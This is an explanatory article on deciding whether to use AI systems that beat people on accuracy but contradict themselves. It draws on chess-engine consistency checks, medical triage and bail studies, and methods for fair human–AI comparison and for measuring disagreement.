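# Deciding whether to use an AI that is more accurate than people but makes incoherent decisions

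## What it means to be accurate and incoherent at once

Some AI systems make better decisions, on average, than the people they would replace, but still give answers that cannot all be right. Chess programs, for example, first surpassed the strongest human players nearly three decades ago, according to *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026). The open-source program Leela Chess Zero rates a position by estimating each side's chance of winning. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating the board doesn't change the position's true value, because none of the rules that still apply depend on the board's orientation. Yet Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, found positions in which rotating the board, or swapping the two sides' set-ups, changed Leela's estimate of the winning chances by up to 69%. Even a beginner could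 tell that at least one estimate in each such pair was wrong.

Such failures are rare in Leela, and they may partly reflect how long an engine searches. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites a replication in which another engine, Stockfish, became much more consistent when it looked further ahead. Still, Leela can be both accurate and incoherent, because accuracy is an average over cases. For decisions, it is how often they match the true answer. For probabilities, it is how close they come to what happened, usually measured by the Brier score, which is the mean squared gap between the stated probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1. A forecast of 70% for something that then happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and lower is better. Incoherence is a relation between particular answers, so an average may not show it at all.

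In an invented example, a model and a doctor judge whether each of 1,000 patients needs a visit. They judge each patient twice, from two descriptions that mean the same thing but are worded differently. The model misjudges 40 patients in the first wording and 40 different patients in the second, while the doctor misjudges the same 100 patients both times. The model is right in 96% of its answers and the doctor in 90%, but the model contradicts itself on 80 patients and the doctor on none. *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation* reports a similar pattern in real data, on a smaller scale. Three runs of one model earned similar overall scores, but any two runs disagreed on 3% to 5% of 408 individual classifications.

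A decision-maker is incoherent when its decisions cannot all be right, given a rule that the true answers must obey. Fluri and colleagues state the general form of such a rule as follows. Whenever a relation P holds among the inputs x₁, …, xₙ, a relation Q must hold among the true answers y₁, …, yₙ. A model f is incoherent if P(x₁, …, xₙ) holds and Q(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)) fails. In their example, a forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, since no team can win without surviving it. A consistency check gives a decision-maker related inputs like these and tests whether its answers obey the rule. Its main advantage is that it works even when nobody knows the right answer, but a failed check shows only that at least one answer is wrong, not which one. People disagree about how much a failed check should count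 against an otherwise accurate model.

Medicine has the same combination, with more at stake. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave triage cases to ten physicians and five large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and answer in text. Each case came with three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient could manage at home, needed to be seen in person, and needed a test or a referral. The right answer was the majority verdict of three physicians on the original case. On the original cases, GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, scored 91.7% and the physicians scored 90.5%. The physicians' score is the human baseline, the measured performance on the same cases of the people who would otherwise decide. The researchers then had the patients' descriptions rewritten in more emotional or colloquial language, intending to keep the clinical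 facts the same, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points.

A loss of that size is larger than the 1.2-point lead, so the model was more accurate than physicians on the original wording but may not be on the messages that real patients send. Some of the loss could come from rewrites that changed the case after all, so Gourabathina and colleagues also looked only at cases where the physicians' majority verdict did not change. The effect was smaller in those cases but still present. GPT-4o lost 3.6 points, averaged over changes of tone and of the patient's stated gender, while the physicians gained 0.8.

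### Four kinds of incoherence

The simplest kind of incoherence is run-to-run variation, in which the same input gets different decisions on different runs. This can happen because language models choose their words partly at random. In *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025) gave four hospital cases to six models, five times each in fresh sessions. Asked about an anaemic heart-failure patient with a haemoglobin of 6.9, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recommended observation in three runs and transfusion in two. Pairwise disagreement measures this variation as the share of pairs of runs (or of equivalent inputs) that get different decisions. Five runs make ten pairs, and a three-to-two split leaves six of them in disagreement, so the pairwise disagreement is 60%.

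That split may not be an error, because the researchers picked cases in which guidelines give little direction and doctors disagree. If transfusing and waiting are equally good, neither answer is wrong, and the rule that each patient has one best treatment does not hold. The variation still matters to the patient, whose treatment depends on chance, but it is weaker evidence of a mistake than an answer that changes when a chessboard is rotated.

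A model can also give different answers to equivalent descriptions. For example, it might tell a patient whose symptoms call for rest at home to see a doctor because she describes them anxiously. The form of the reply can also change the answer. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which the facts of an asthma attack stayed the same and only the form of the reply varied. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 runs when it could answer in prose, and in none of 25 when it had to pick one of four letters.

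These tests show incoherence only if the descriptions are equivalent, which is hard to guarantee. In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) point out that common automatic measures of similarity can score "has chest pain" and "denies chest pain" as very similar. Human checking catches more. A physician who reviewed 60 rewritten cases for Fraile Navarro and colleagues judged that eight had changed the urgency or the content, and the team replaced them. Not every test finds a problem, either. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), rewording patients' stated values changed the decisions of three frontier models in under 9% of trials on average. The researchers could not statistically distinguish this from the 3% rate they saw when they repeated the same question.

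Logical and ordering rules link different inputs. If two patients differ only in that one is sicker, the sicker patient's case is at least as urgent, so a model that sends the patient with mild pneumonia to hospital and the one with severe pneumonia home has made at least one mistake. The same rule applies outside medicine. Fluri and colleagues found suspects to whom GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, would grant bail only if their criminal records were worse.

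ChatGPT Health, the consumer health adviser that OpenAI launched in January 2026, seems to have broken an ordering rule in its suicide alerts, which are meant to point users at high risk to a crisis line. Girish Nadkarni, a senior researcher on the first independent test of the product, described the alerts in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) as "inverted relative to clinical risk". The counts are in the supplement to the study, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. Two patients who had a method in mind never triggered the alert in 32 attempts each, while one without a method triggered it in 23 of 32. Those patients also differed in other ways, so the comparison depends on how clinicians ranked their risk. A cleaner comparison comes from different versions of the message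 for a single patient with a method in mind. The alert appeared in all 16 versions that gave only symptoms and history, and in none of the 16 that added laboratory values and vital signs.

Finally, a recommendation can contradict the model's own stated reasoning. In the same study, ChatGPT Health told one patient with type 1 diabetes that the results were "most consistent with early or mild diabetic ketoacidosis", a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, and then chose the option of seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Under the guidelines, such patients should go to the emergency department. The advice contradicts the explanation only when combined with those guidelines, and reasoning and advice seldom contradict each other without an added premise. Mount Sinai also describes an asthma case in which the explanation identified early signs of respiratory failure and the advice was still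 to wait. The explanations in the supplement are milder than that summary suggests, since two of the five describe the patient as not in obvious respiratory failure.

It is uncertain how far these lapses generalise. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the study's original prompts to six other models, all six sent the diabetic patient to the emergency department in every run. A model's stated reasoning may also have little to do with how it reached its answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), an evaluation on 150 medical exam questions, warns that a model can make up a plausible explanation after reaching an answer, and that its reasons can vary even when its answers don't. Checking that a model's advice always matches its explanation is therefore a fairly weak test.

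### Coherence and correspondence

Psychologists who study human judgment met this problem long before language models existed. Kenneth Hammond argued that his field was judging people by two standards without noticing. One is correspondence, or whether answers fit the world, such as whether it rains when a forecaster says it will or whether a patient has the disease a doctor diagnosed. The other is coherence, or whether answers fit each other and the rules of logic and probability. Researchers who tested coherence tended to report that people reason badly, while those who tested correspondence tended to report that people do rather well. Both could be right because they were measuring different things. Much the same happens with AI now, when one team publishes a model's score against physicians and another publishes its contradictions.

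Accuracy and coherence are related, though. If a set of answers is incoherent, at least one must be wrong, because facts don't contradict each other. But answers can be coherent and still be wrong. For example, someone who gives a fair coin a 90% chance of heads and a 10% chance of tails is coherent, because the probabilities add up to 100%, but both probabilities are wrong.

Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, ran 45 real cases ten times each through 22 ChatGPT models, asking whether the person needed emergency care, an ordinary appointment or no professional care. The old gpt-3.5-turbo was right in 45% of its answers and the later o4-mini-high in 69%. Yet the older model was more consistent, with a mix of right and wrong answers in only 11% of cases, against 44% for o4-mini-high. This was largely because it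 repeated its mistakes. It got 49% of the cases wrong on all ten runs, against 9% for the later model, and all its mistakes were to advise more urgent care than the person needed. A rule of sending everybody to a doctor would be even more coherent. Choosing the more coherent of two systems can therefore mean choosing the less accurate one, though this is only one pair of models, and Kopka and colleagues found no clear trend in variability over time.

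### Three policies

Whoever answers for the decisions, whether a hospital, a court or an employer, can respond to an accurate but incoherent model in three ways.

One option is to use the model as it is, mainly because it makes fewer errors. If the model errs on 8 patients in 100 and the staff err on 10, handing the decisions back to the staff harms two more patients in every 100, however foolish the model's errors look. The staff's decisions may not be coherent either. In *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), clinicians' treatment recommendations shifted significantly when a case was presented as a conversation or a summary instead of an ordinary case description, while the models' average recommendations stayed about the same.

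Another option is to let people override the model, replacing its decision with their own. The best reason to allow this is that the model has only the information somebody typed in. A doctor at the bedside can see that the patient is grey and sweating, or learn that she lives alone, and average results on written cases cannot show how much such knowledge helps. Somebody also has to answer for the result. Because their six models were inconsistent, Landon and colleagues conclude that clinicians should treat the output as one opinion among many and keep final responsibility.

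The remaining policy is a case-by-case audit, in which the model decides most cases and a person decides those that a test marks as suspect. Fluri and colleagues suggest something close to this, with looser checks that would catch more possible errors and people vetting what the checks find. A hospital cannot have a doctor reconsider every decision, but it might manage a second look at the one patient in twenty for whom the model's decision changes with the wording, and it would keep the model's accuracy on the rest. This improves decisions only if the model tends to get the suspect cases wrong and the reviewer does better on them, and conflicting answers alone don't establish either condition.

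Overrides and audits both depend on how people treat a machine's advice, and researchers have described two opposite tendencies. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it errs less than people do. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine fails to flag. An incoherent model makes algorithm aversion more likely whenever its contradictions come to light. In ordinary use, however, each patient's case is entered once, in one wording, so users see no contradiction and may accept the output without enough checking.

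## Checking that the model really decides better than people

Before weighing a model's contradictions, whoever is responsible should check that it really makes fewer errors than the people it would replace. If it only appears more accurate because the test was flawed, there may be no reason to use it.

### What a fair comparison needs

The model and the people should judge the same cases from the same information, but even then a test can handicap one side. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a comment in *Nature Medicine*, lists eight studies in which AI systems outscored physicians on diagnosis or treatment planning. In three of them, the physicians had to consult actors playing patients through typed chat. In one of these, a Google model put the right diagnosis first in 78% of scenarios, compared with 66% for 20 primary-care physicians. Both sides had the same information,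 but the physicians were not used to typed chat, and in a clinic they could also have examined the patient. The study is therefore better evidence about who should answer a chat service than about who should run a clinic.

An AI should be compared with the people who would otherwise make the decision. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* describes a well-known test that compared COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, with 400 people recruited online who read short descriptions of real defendants. The people were right 62% of the time and COMPAS 65%, but a court can't tell from this whether the tool is more accurate than its own judges. Qualified people can also be the wrong baseline. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, reported that Microsoft's tool was more than twice as accurate as generalists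 on complex cases. Generalists often refer such patients to specialists, so a hospital would want to know how the tool compares with specialists.

The reference answer should come from neither the physicians nor the AI being compared. Physicians who both set the reference and take the test are grading themselves, and an AI grader applies its own standards. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), three leading models graded answers to one set of diagnostic cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave an average score of 74%, the same as physician graders, while GPT-5 gave 59% and Claude Opus 4.6 gave 57%. The graders didn't systematically favour their own model's answers, but the 17-point gap between graders is larger than the 12-point lead in the typed-chat study.

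Finally, evaluators should break down the results by type of case. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients have an emergency. The model is right about 855 of the 900 other patients and 60 of the emergencies, while the doctors are right about 810 and 90. The model is more accurate overall, at 91.5% compared with 90%, but it misses 40 emergencies while the doctors miss 10.

### When nobody learns the right answer

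In some fields, the selective-labels problem leaves the reference answer missing for many of the cases that matter most. For example, a judge who decides on bail has to predict what a defendant would do if released, but the court finds out only if the judge releases him. *The Selective Labels Problem* explains that the judges' decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes, so the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample.

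Suppose an algorithm would release a defendant whom the judge jailed. A researcher could guess how the defendant would have behaved if released by looking at released defendants with the same age, charge and record. But the judge may have jailed him for something that isn't in the file, such as a threat made in the courtroom. In that case the guess is too optimistic and makes the algorithm look better than it is.

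Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, got around part of the problem because courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. If lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80, the researchers can take the lenient judges' 90 and let the algorithm jail the ten it rates as riskiest. They then compare crime among the remaining 80 with crime among the 80 whom the strict judges released. The judges really did release everyone the algorithm leaves free, so the researchers don't have to guess how those defendants would have behaved.

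This method works only for policies that jail more people than the lenient judges did. Evaluating a policy that would release people whom even those judges jailed still requires assumptions about what those people would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues' best-known figures come from simulating a policy that no court had tried. In the simulation, the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime.

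Judges may also have goals other than preventing the outcome the algorithm predicts. A judge who cares mainly about violent crime might do badly on crime overall but well by her own standard. Kleinberg and colleagues checked this and found that an algorithm could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities. Since the judges were the right human baseline, this is fairly strong evidence that an algorithm could improve on their decisions, though the exact size of the gain is less certain.

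The problem is milder in medicine. Doctors confirm diagnoses mostly in patients they choose to test, so if they send a sick person home untested, the disease may never enter the records that researchers later use as the reference.

### Language models against physicians

In a much broader comparison, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, published in *Science* in April 2026, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1 series in six experiments. Five compared its answers on written cases with those of hundreds of physicians, many of whom had answered the same cases in earlier studies.

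The model did well in all five, but its lead varied a lot. On five cases about how to manage a patient, its median score was 89%, against 34% for physicians using conventional resources. On six diagnostic cases the medians were 97% and 74%, but with so few cases the estimated difference of 20 points had a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 40.9, which just includes no difference. The researchers also counted how many "cannot-miss" diagnoses the model and the physicians listed. These are the dangerous diagnoses a doctor must consider at the start, and they are where a hospital would most want the model to do better. The model's median was 92%, not significantly better than that of senior or junior physicians.

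In the sixth experiment, Brodeur and colleagues randomly selected 76 real cases from the emergency room of a Boston hospital and took the written record at three stages: the first triage, the emergency physician's assessment, and admission to a ward or intensive care. At each stage, o1, the older GPT-4o and two senior physicians each listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing who had written them. The blinding worked, since one scorer answered "can't tell" for 84% of the lists and the other for 94%.

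| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

Each percentage is the share of cases in which the list contained the right diagnosis or something very close to it. At triage, o1 got nine more patients right than the better physician did. By admission, when everyone had more information, the difference was two patients.

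The design is good, with real cases, equal information and blind scoring, but it compared the model with only two physicians, both specialists in internal medicine rather than emergency medicine. The scorers gave identical marks only 54% of the time. The task was to name diagnoses from text, whereas emergency doctors, as Brodeur and colleagues point out, mostly decide how urgent a case is, what to do immediately and where the patient should go. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, the computer scientist Gustavo Carneiro criticised the press release for claiming that the model had outperformed doctors in "emergency room decisions", when its task was to give second opinions. The preprint had made a stronger claim in its title, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), but the published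 version dropped "superhuman".

Later models have also beaten physicians. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) compared eight Polish physicians with four general-purpose models and Doctorina, a commercial medical system built on language models. In 150 invented primary-care cases, each questioned a simulated patient, then gave a diagnosis and a plan. Physician reviewers rated the plans.

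| | Right main diagnosis | Poor or very poor treatment plan |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorina | 82.0% | 7.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 78.7% | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.0% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 70.7% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.7% | 20.7% |
| Physicians | 57.0% | 26.3% |

Nkansah and colleagues ran Doctorina twice, and it beat the physicians by 25.0 points in one run and 23.7 in the other. But its diagnoses varied considerably between runs. Of the 143 cases in which both runs produced a valid diagnosis, it got 17 right in one run and wrong in the other.

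Most of the authors work for the company behind Doctorina, and the cases were synthetic. Reviewers also rated the four general-purpose models in a separate batch from the physicians, so those comparisons are less reliable. Nkansah and colleagues cite a review of 83 earlier studies that found no detectable difference between generative AI and physicians overall, though AI did worse than expert physicians. The review judged 76% of those studies to be at high risk of bias. Newer results favour AI much more, but mostly on simulated or carefully prepared cases.

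### How a lead can mislead

Three large tests in medicine give reasons for caution, though none of them compared a model with clinicians on the same cases. One did not test people, another compared members of the public with and without a chatbot, and the third compared clinicians with and without AI assistance.

The first is the ChatGPT Health test, which shows how an average can hide a dangerous group of cases from a buyer. The researchers wrote 60 vignettes and ran each under 16 conditions, for 960 responses. The conditions varied the patient's race and gender, whether anything stood in the way of getting care, and whether the message played down the symptoms. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians, reports that three physicians had independently set the right level of urgency. *ChatGPT Health performance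 in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports that the product recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 52% of emergencies, and more urgent care than needed in 65% of non-urgent cases. Yet when Fraile Navarro and colleagues used the released data to count its answers to the 60 vignettes in their basic form, 80% were acceptable.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues traced the 52% to 33 of 64 responses, and all 64 were to four vignettes about asthma or diabetic ketoacidosis. ChatGPT Health got one of the four wrong in their basic versions. epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) notes that it also recognised classic emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis, which the 52% doesn't cover. When the message played down the symptoms, the odds of a less urgent recommendation were 11.7 times as high. The test is therefore good evidence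 that the product can fail badly on some emergencies, but not of how many real emergencies it would miss. It also doesn't show that a nurse or doctor would miss fewer, because none took the test.

The under-triage rate also depends on how researchers ask the question. On the same four vignettes, six other models under-triaged 17% of the time with the original prompt and 50% when they answered patient-style messages in free text. All of those free-text answers still advised same-day care, which the scoring counted as one level too low. A model's stated confidence can't replace a separate check of emergencies. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the chatbots expressed high confidence in all 23 emergencies they under-triaged, and in 96% of all answers with a confidence rating.

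A model's lead over people can also disappear when real users supply the information. Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a randomised study at Oxford with 1,298 people in the UK, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Participants imagined themselves as the patient and used GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home.

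Given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They chose the right action no more often than the control group, and named a relevant condition less often.

Part of the loss came from users leaving out necessary information, as they did in the first message of 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely. The models' replies included a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of conversations, but users often left it out of their final answer, which added to the loss. Wording also affected the advice. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a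 dark room.

These are old models, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information. Simulated users are not a safe way to test this, because the models in the same study did better with them than with people, and the two sets of results were only weakly correlated. For a consumer chatbot, the control group is the right human baseline, since people at home would otherwise search the internet or guess. For a hospital that wants to replace a triage nurse, the study shows only that scores on complete, tidy cases may not predict how well a model does with people.

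Better decisions may not produce measurable improvements in health. In a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of the country's primary care, to work with or without a GPT-4o tool that read their notes and commented on them. In the 2,000 visits that expert reviewers examined, the odds of an appropriate recorded diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the tool, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. An earlier study in the same network also found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*.

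But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the estimated odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77), but the confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08. The result is compatible with a range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

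The tool may still be useful despite the trial's result. Failures were rare, which makes a modest benefit hard to detect, and the clinical officers were free to ignore the advice. The tool may also have improved the notes more than the care, since the reviewers judged what the clinical officers wrote down. Whatever the explanation, a hospital can't assume that a tool that scores higher on diagnosis will make patients healthier.

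### The minimum evidence

A claim that a model is "more accurate than people" should specify the task and the people. At a minimum, the model and the people who now do that task should judge the same recent cases, taken from the place where the model would be used. The model should get the input it would get in use, including vague messages from patients, and the people should have their usual information and tools. Someone else should set the reference answers without seeing either side's decisions, and any graders should not know whether an answer came from the model or a person. If past decisions determine which outcomes are known, the comparison needs a way to handle the missing outcomes, such as Kleinberg and colleagues' method.

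The lead also has to be larger than chance could easily produce. Suppose the model and the people judge the same n cases, and the model alone is right on b of them and the people alone on c. The lead is then (b − c)/n, and its standard error is approximately √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n. In the invented example with 1,000 patients, if b is 60 and c is 45, the lead is 1.5 points and the standard error is about 1 point. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 3.5 points, which includes zero, so even 1,000 cases would not establish that the model was better.

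Dangerous cases need a separate sample. If a model misses none of n emergencies, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which is 5% for 60 emergencies. Higher overall accuracy should not be enough if the model does worse than people on dangerous cases, or if there are too few of them to tell. The extra weight these cases deserve depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

Among the tests of language models, Brodeur and colleagues' emergency-room experiment comes closest to this standard. It supports the claim that o1 named the right diagnosis from early hospital notes more often than two internal medicine specialists did. A hospital that wanted a model to set triage levels would have to repeat the experiment with its own triage staff and its own patients' messages, testing judgments of urgency instead of diagnoses. To claim that its patients would also do better, the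 hospital would need a trial that measured their health.

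## Testing the model and the people it would replace for incoherence

A model can be more accurate than the staff it would replace and still contradict itself often. Measuring how often it does so is usually easier than measuring its accuracy, because consistency checks need no reference answers. The staff should go through the same checks. If they contradict themselves as often as the model does, its contradictions are a poor reason to keep the staff making the decisions.

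### Building a check

Most of the checks a hospital might want fit a general form that Fluri and colleagues gave, in which a relation P among the inputs guarantees a relation Q among the true answers. For a rewording check, P is "these two messages describe the same patient" and Q is "the two answers are the same". For an ordering check, P is "the second patient differs only in being sicker" and Q is "the second answer is at least as urgent". If a set of answers breaks Q, at least one of them is wrong, but a pass proves much less because the test may have missed the model's contradictions.

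Experts should accept the rules before they see any of the model's answers, because exceptions are easy to overlook. For example, a sicker patient usually needs hospital care more, but not if she has chosen comfort care at home. Fluri and colleagues mostly used rules without exceptions, so that every violation would be a real error, even though this meant finding fewer violations.

The next step is to build matched inputs by changing one thing at a time, and to have someone who hasn't seen the model's answers confirm that P holds. Skipping this check can ruin the test. In the triage study, a physician found that eight of 60 rewritten cases had changed in urgency or content. If the researchers had left those cases in, a perfect model could have given different answers to the two cases in 13% of the pairs.

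The tester then needs to run each input several times to tell whether an answer changed because of the wording or would have changed anyway. If two wordings of a case get different answers 12% of the time, and two runs of the same wording do so 9% of the time, the change in wording accounts for only three percentage points. When Fluri and colleagues made this comparison for paraphrased forecasting questions, randomness explained less than a fifth of the large gaps between answers.

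The test runs should use the same set-up as the hospital will. Language models have a setting called temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of words. Setting it to zero should in principle make the output repeatable. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two small models. At temperature zero, twenty identical requests produced twenty identical replies in all twelve test conditions, but only while the computer handled one request at a time. When it was also handling other requests, as it would in a busy hospital, the replies varied in four of the twelve conditions. The underlying software can matter too. *Measuring Stability Beyond Accuracy in Small Open-Source Medical Large Language Models* (D'Amario, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) reran medical questions on a different graphics card with a newer software build, and the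 answers changed significantly while accuracy stayed about the same.

Finally, someone has to decide whether two answers amount to the same decision. This is simple when the model picks from a list and much harder when it writes prose. A second language model could do the judging, but it may be incoherent too. D'Amario and colleagues planned to have GPT-4o classify the answers and gave up because its classifications were inconsistent. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), several models graded chatbot conversations in three runs, and the most reliable one gave the same judgment every time in only 61.3% of cases.

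### Counting disagreements

A common way to report the results is the share of cases whose answer changed at least once. That figure depends on how many times the tester ran each case. Suppose that on each run a model has probability p of giving the less usual of two answers. Two runs disagree if one gives the usual answer and the other doesn't, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The probability of at least one disagreement in k runs is 1 − pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ, which rises towards 1 as k grows. With p at 0.1, the two measures come apart quickly:

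| Runs per case | At least one disagreement | Pairwise disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18% | 18% |
| 3 | 27% | 18% |
| 5 | 41% | 18% |
| 10 | 65% | 18% |
| 20 | 88% | 18% |

The expected rate of pairwise disagreement doesn't change with the number of runs, because every pair of runs has the same 2p(1 − p) chance of disagreeing. Twenty runs make 190 pairs and two runs make only one, so extra runs just make the estimate more precise. *Rating Roulette* offers some empirical support. It measured agreement between runs with a statistic that corrects for chance, and found no significant difference between three runs and five.

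A vendor that ran each case three times and a hospital that ran each case ten times can compare their rates of pairwise disagreement, but not the share of cases in which the answer changed at least once. Pairwise disagreement also sets a minimum on the error rate when each case has one right answer. But it is an average, so a figure of 5% could mean that one case in ten is equally likely to get either answer and the rest never change, or that every case has a 2.6% chance of an unusual answer on each run. A hospital could send the unstable cases in the first pattern to a doctor, but it couldn't do much about the second. Testers should therefore also report how the disagreements are spread over the cases.

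### Chess and bail

Fluri and colleagues' experiments on the chess program Leela are still among the largest consistency checks on a system that is clearly better than people. Besides the rules about rotating or reflecting the board and swapping the two sides' set-ups, the researchers used two others. Playing a forced move shouldn't change the evaluation, because the player has no choice. Playing Leela's recommended move shouldn't change it either, apart from a tiny drift that the researchers ignored. Leela rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), so a gap of 1.0 between two evaluations that should match is the distance between a draw and a certain win. The table gives the share of tests in which the gap exceeded each size.

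| Rule | Tests | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 | Over 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | under 0.01% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | under 0.01% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Swapped positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

The failure rate depends mostly on how large a gap counts as a failure. One pawnless board in five broke the rotation rule if a gap of 0.05 counts, and about one in 1,100 if only gaps over 0.5 count. The rows are also not strictly comparable. For rotations, the researchers generated artificial positions, applied seven transformations to each and kept the largest gap, so each board had many chances to fail. For swapped positions, they used boards from a database of games and made one comparison for each board.

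Rare failures can still lose games. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. Its estimate fell to zero after that move, because White could then force checkmate.

When Fluri and colleagues let Leela examine eight times as many positions before answering, the number of failures fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6. On average, each doubling of the search reduced failures by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.9, so eliminating them this way would take a lot of computation.

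They also replaced random sampling with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly modified the positions that had produced the largest gaps. With a stronger version of Leela, gaps over 0.75 appeared in 0.01% of random positions and in 0.08% to 0.2% of those the algorithm found. The share of positions with small gaps fell from 15% to about 9%. A guided search is therefore useful for finding a system's worst contradictions, but it gives a poor estimate of how often users will meet one.

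A smaller experiment on a model that classified human-rights cases showed the same effect. Rewording a random fact rarely changed the verdict, and did so only when the model had been close to undecided. But rewording the fact the model weighted most heavily reversed half of the "no violation" verdicts.

To test bail decisions, Fluri and colleagues took the records of 1,560 suspects and made ten altered copies of each, changing only the seriousness of the charge or the number of past crimes. In 78 cases, or 5%, GPT-3.5-turbo refused bail on the original record but granted it when the record was worse. The 5% counts suspects for whom this happened at least once in several comparisons, so the rate per comparison was probably lower. The researchers suspected that the model did fairly well because each record contained only a few facts, so it could easily apply a simple and mostly consistent rule.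 A full case file would be a harder test. GPT-3.5-turbo is also long out of date, so the experiment is now more useful as a design for testing other models than as evidence about current ones.

### Orders that change while the score doesn't

A clinical agent is a language model that works inside a medical record system, where it can look up results, order tests, request medication and place referrals. Testers usually run such an agent once per task and record a pass or a fail. To find out what this misses, Bellibatlu and colleagues ran each of 50 tasks from MedAgentBench, a widely used test of clinical agents, five times with exactly the same input. They tested two models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, each at a temperature near zero (0.05) and at a more usual one (0.7), for a total of 1,000 runs.

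To decide whether two orders were the same, they compared where the agent sent each one and everything in it. For a measure limited more strictly to clinical content, they compared only the codes, recorded values, medications and doses, and ignored labels. "Orthopaedic surgical referral" and "Orthopedic surgery referral" with the same procedure code therefore counted as the same content. They left out tasks in which the agent never ordered anything.

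| Number of tasks, unless marked | Qwen, 0.05 | Qwen, 0.7 | Llama, 0.05 | Llama, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent ordered something in at least one run | 20 | 20 | 21 | 43 |
| Orders differed between runs | 3 | 10 | 11 | 43 |
| Pairwise disagreement | 8% | 29% | 33% | 78% |
| Order missing in some runs | 0 | 4 | 1 | 26 |
| Clinical content differed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Orders differed, pass or fail didn't | 3 | 10 | 3 | 22 |

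At the higher temperature, Llama's orders differed between runs in all 43 tasks, but in 22 of them the benchmark's verdict was the same every time. Anyone who looked only at the verdicts would have thought the agent was stable on those tasks.

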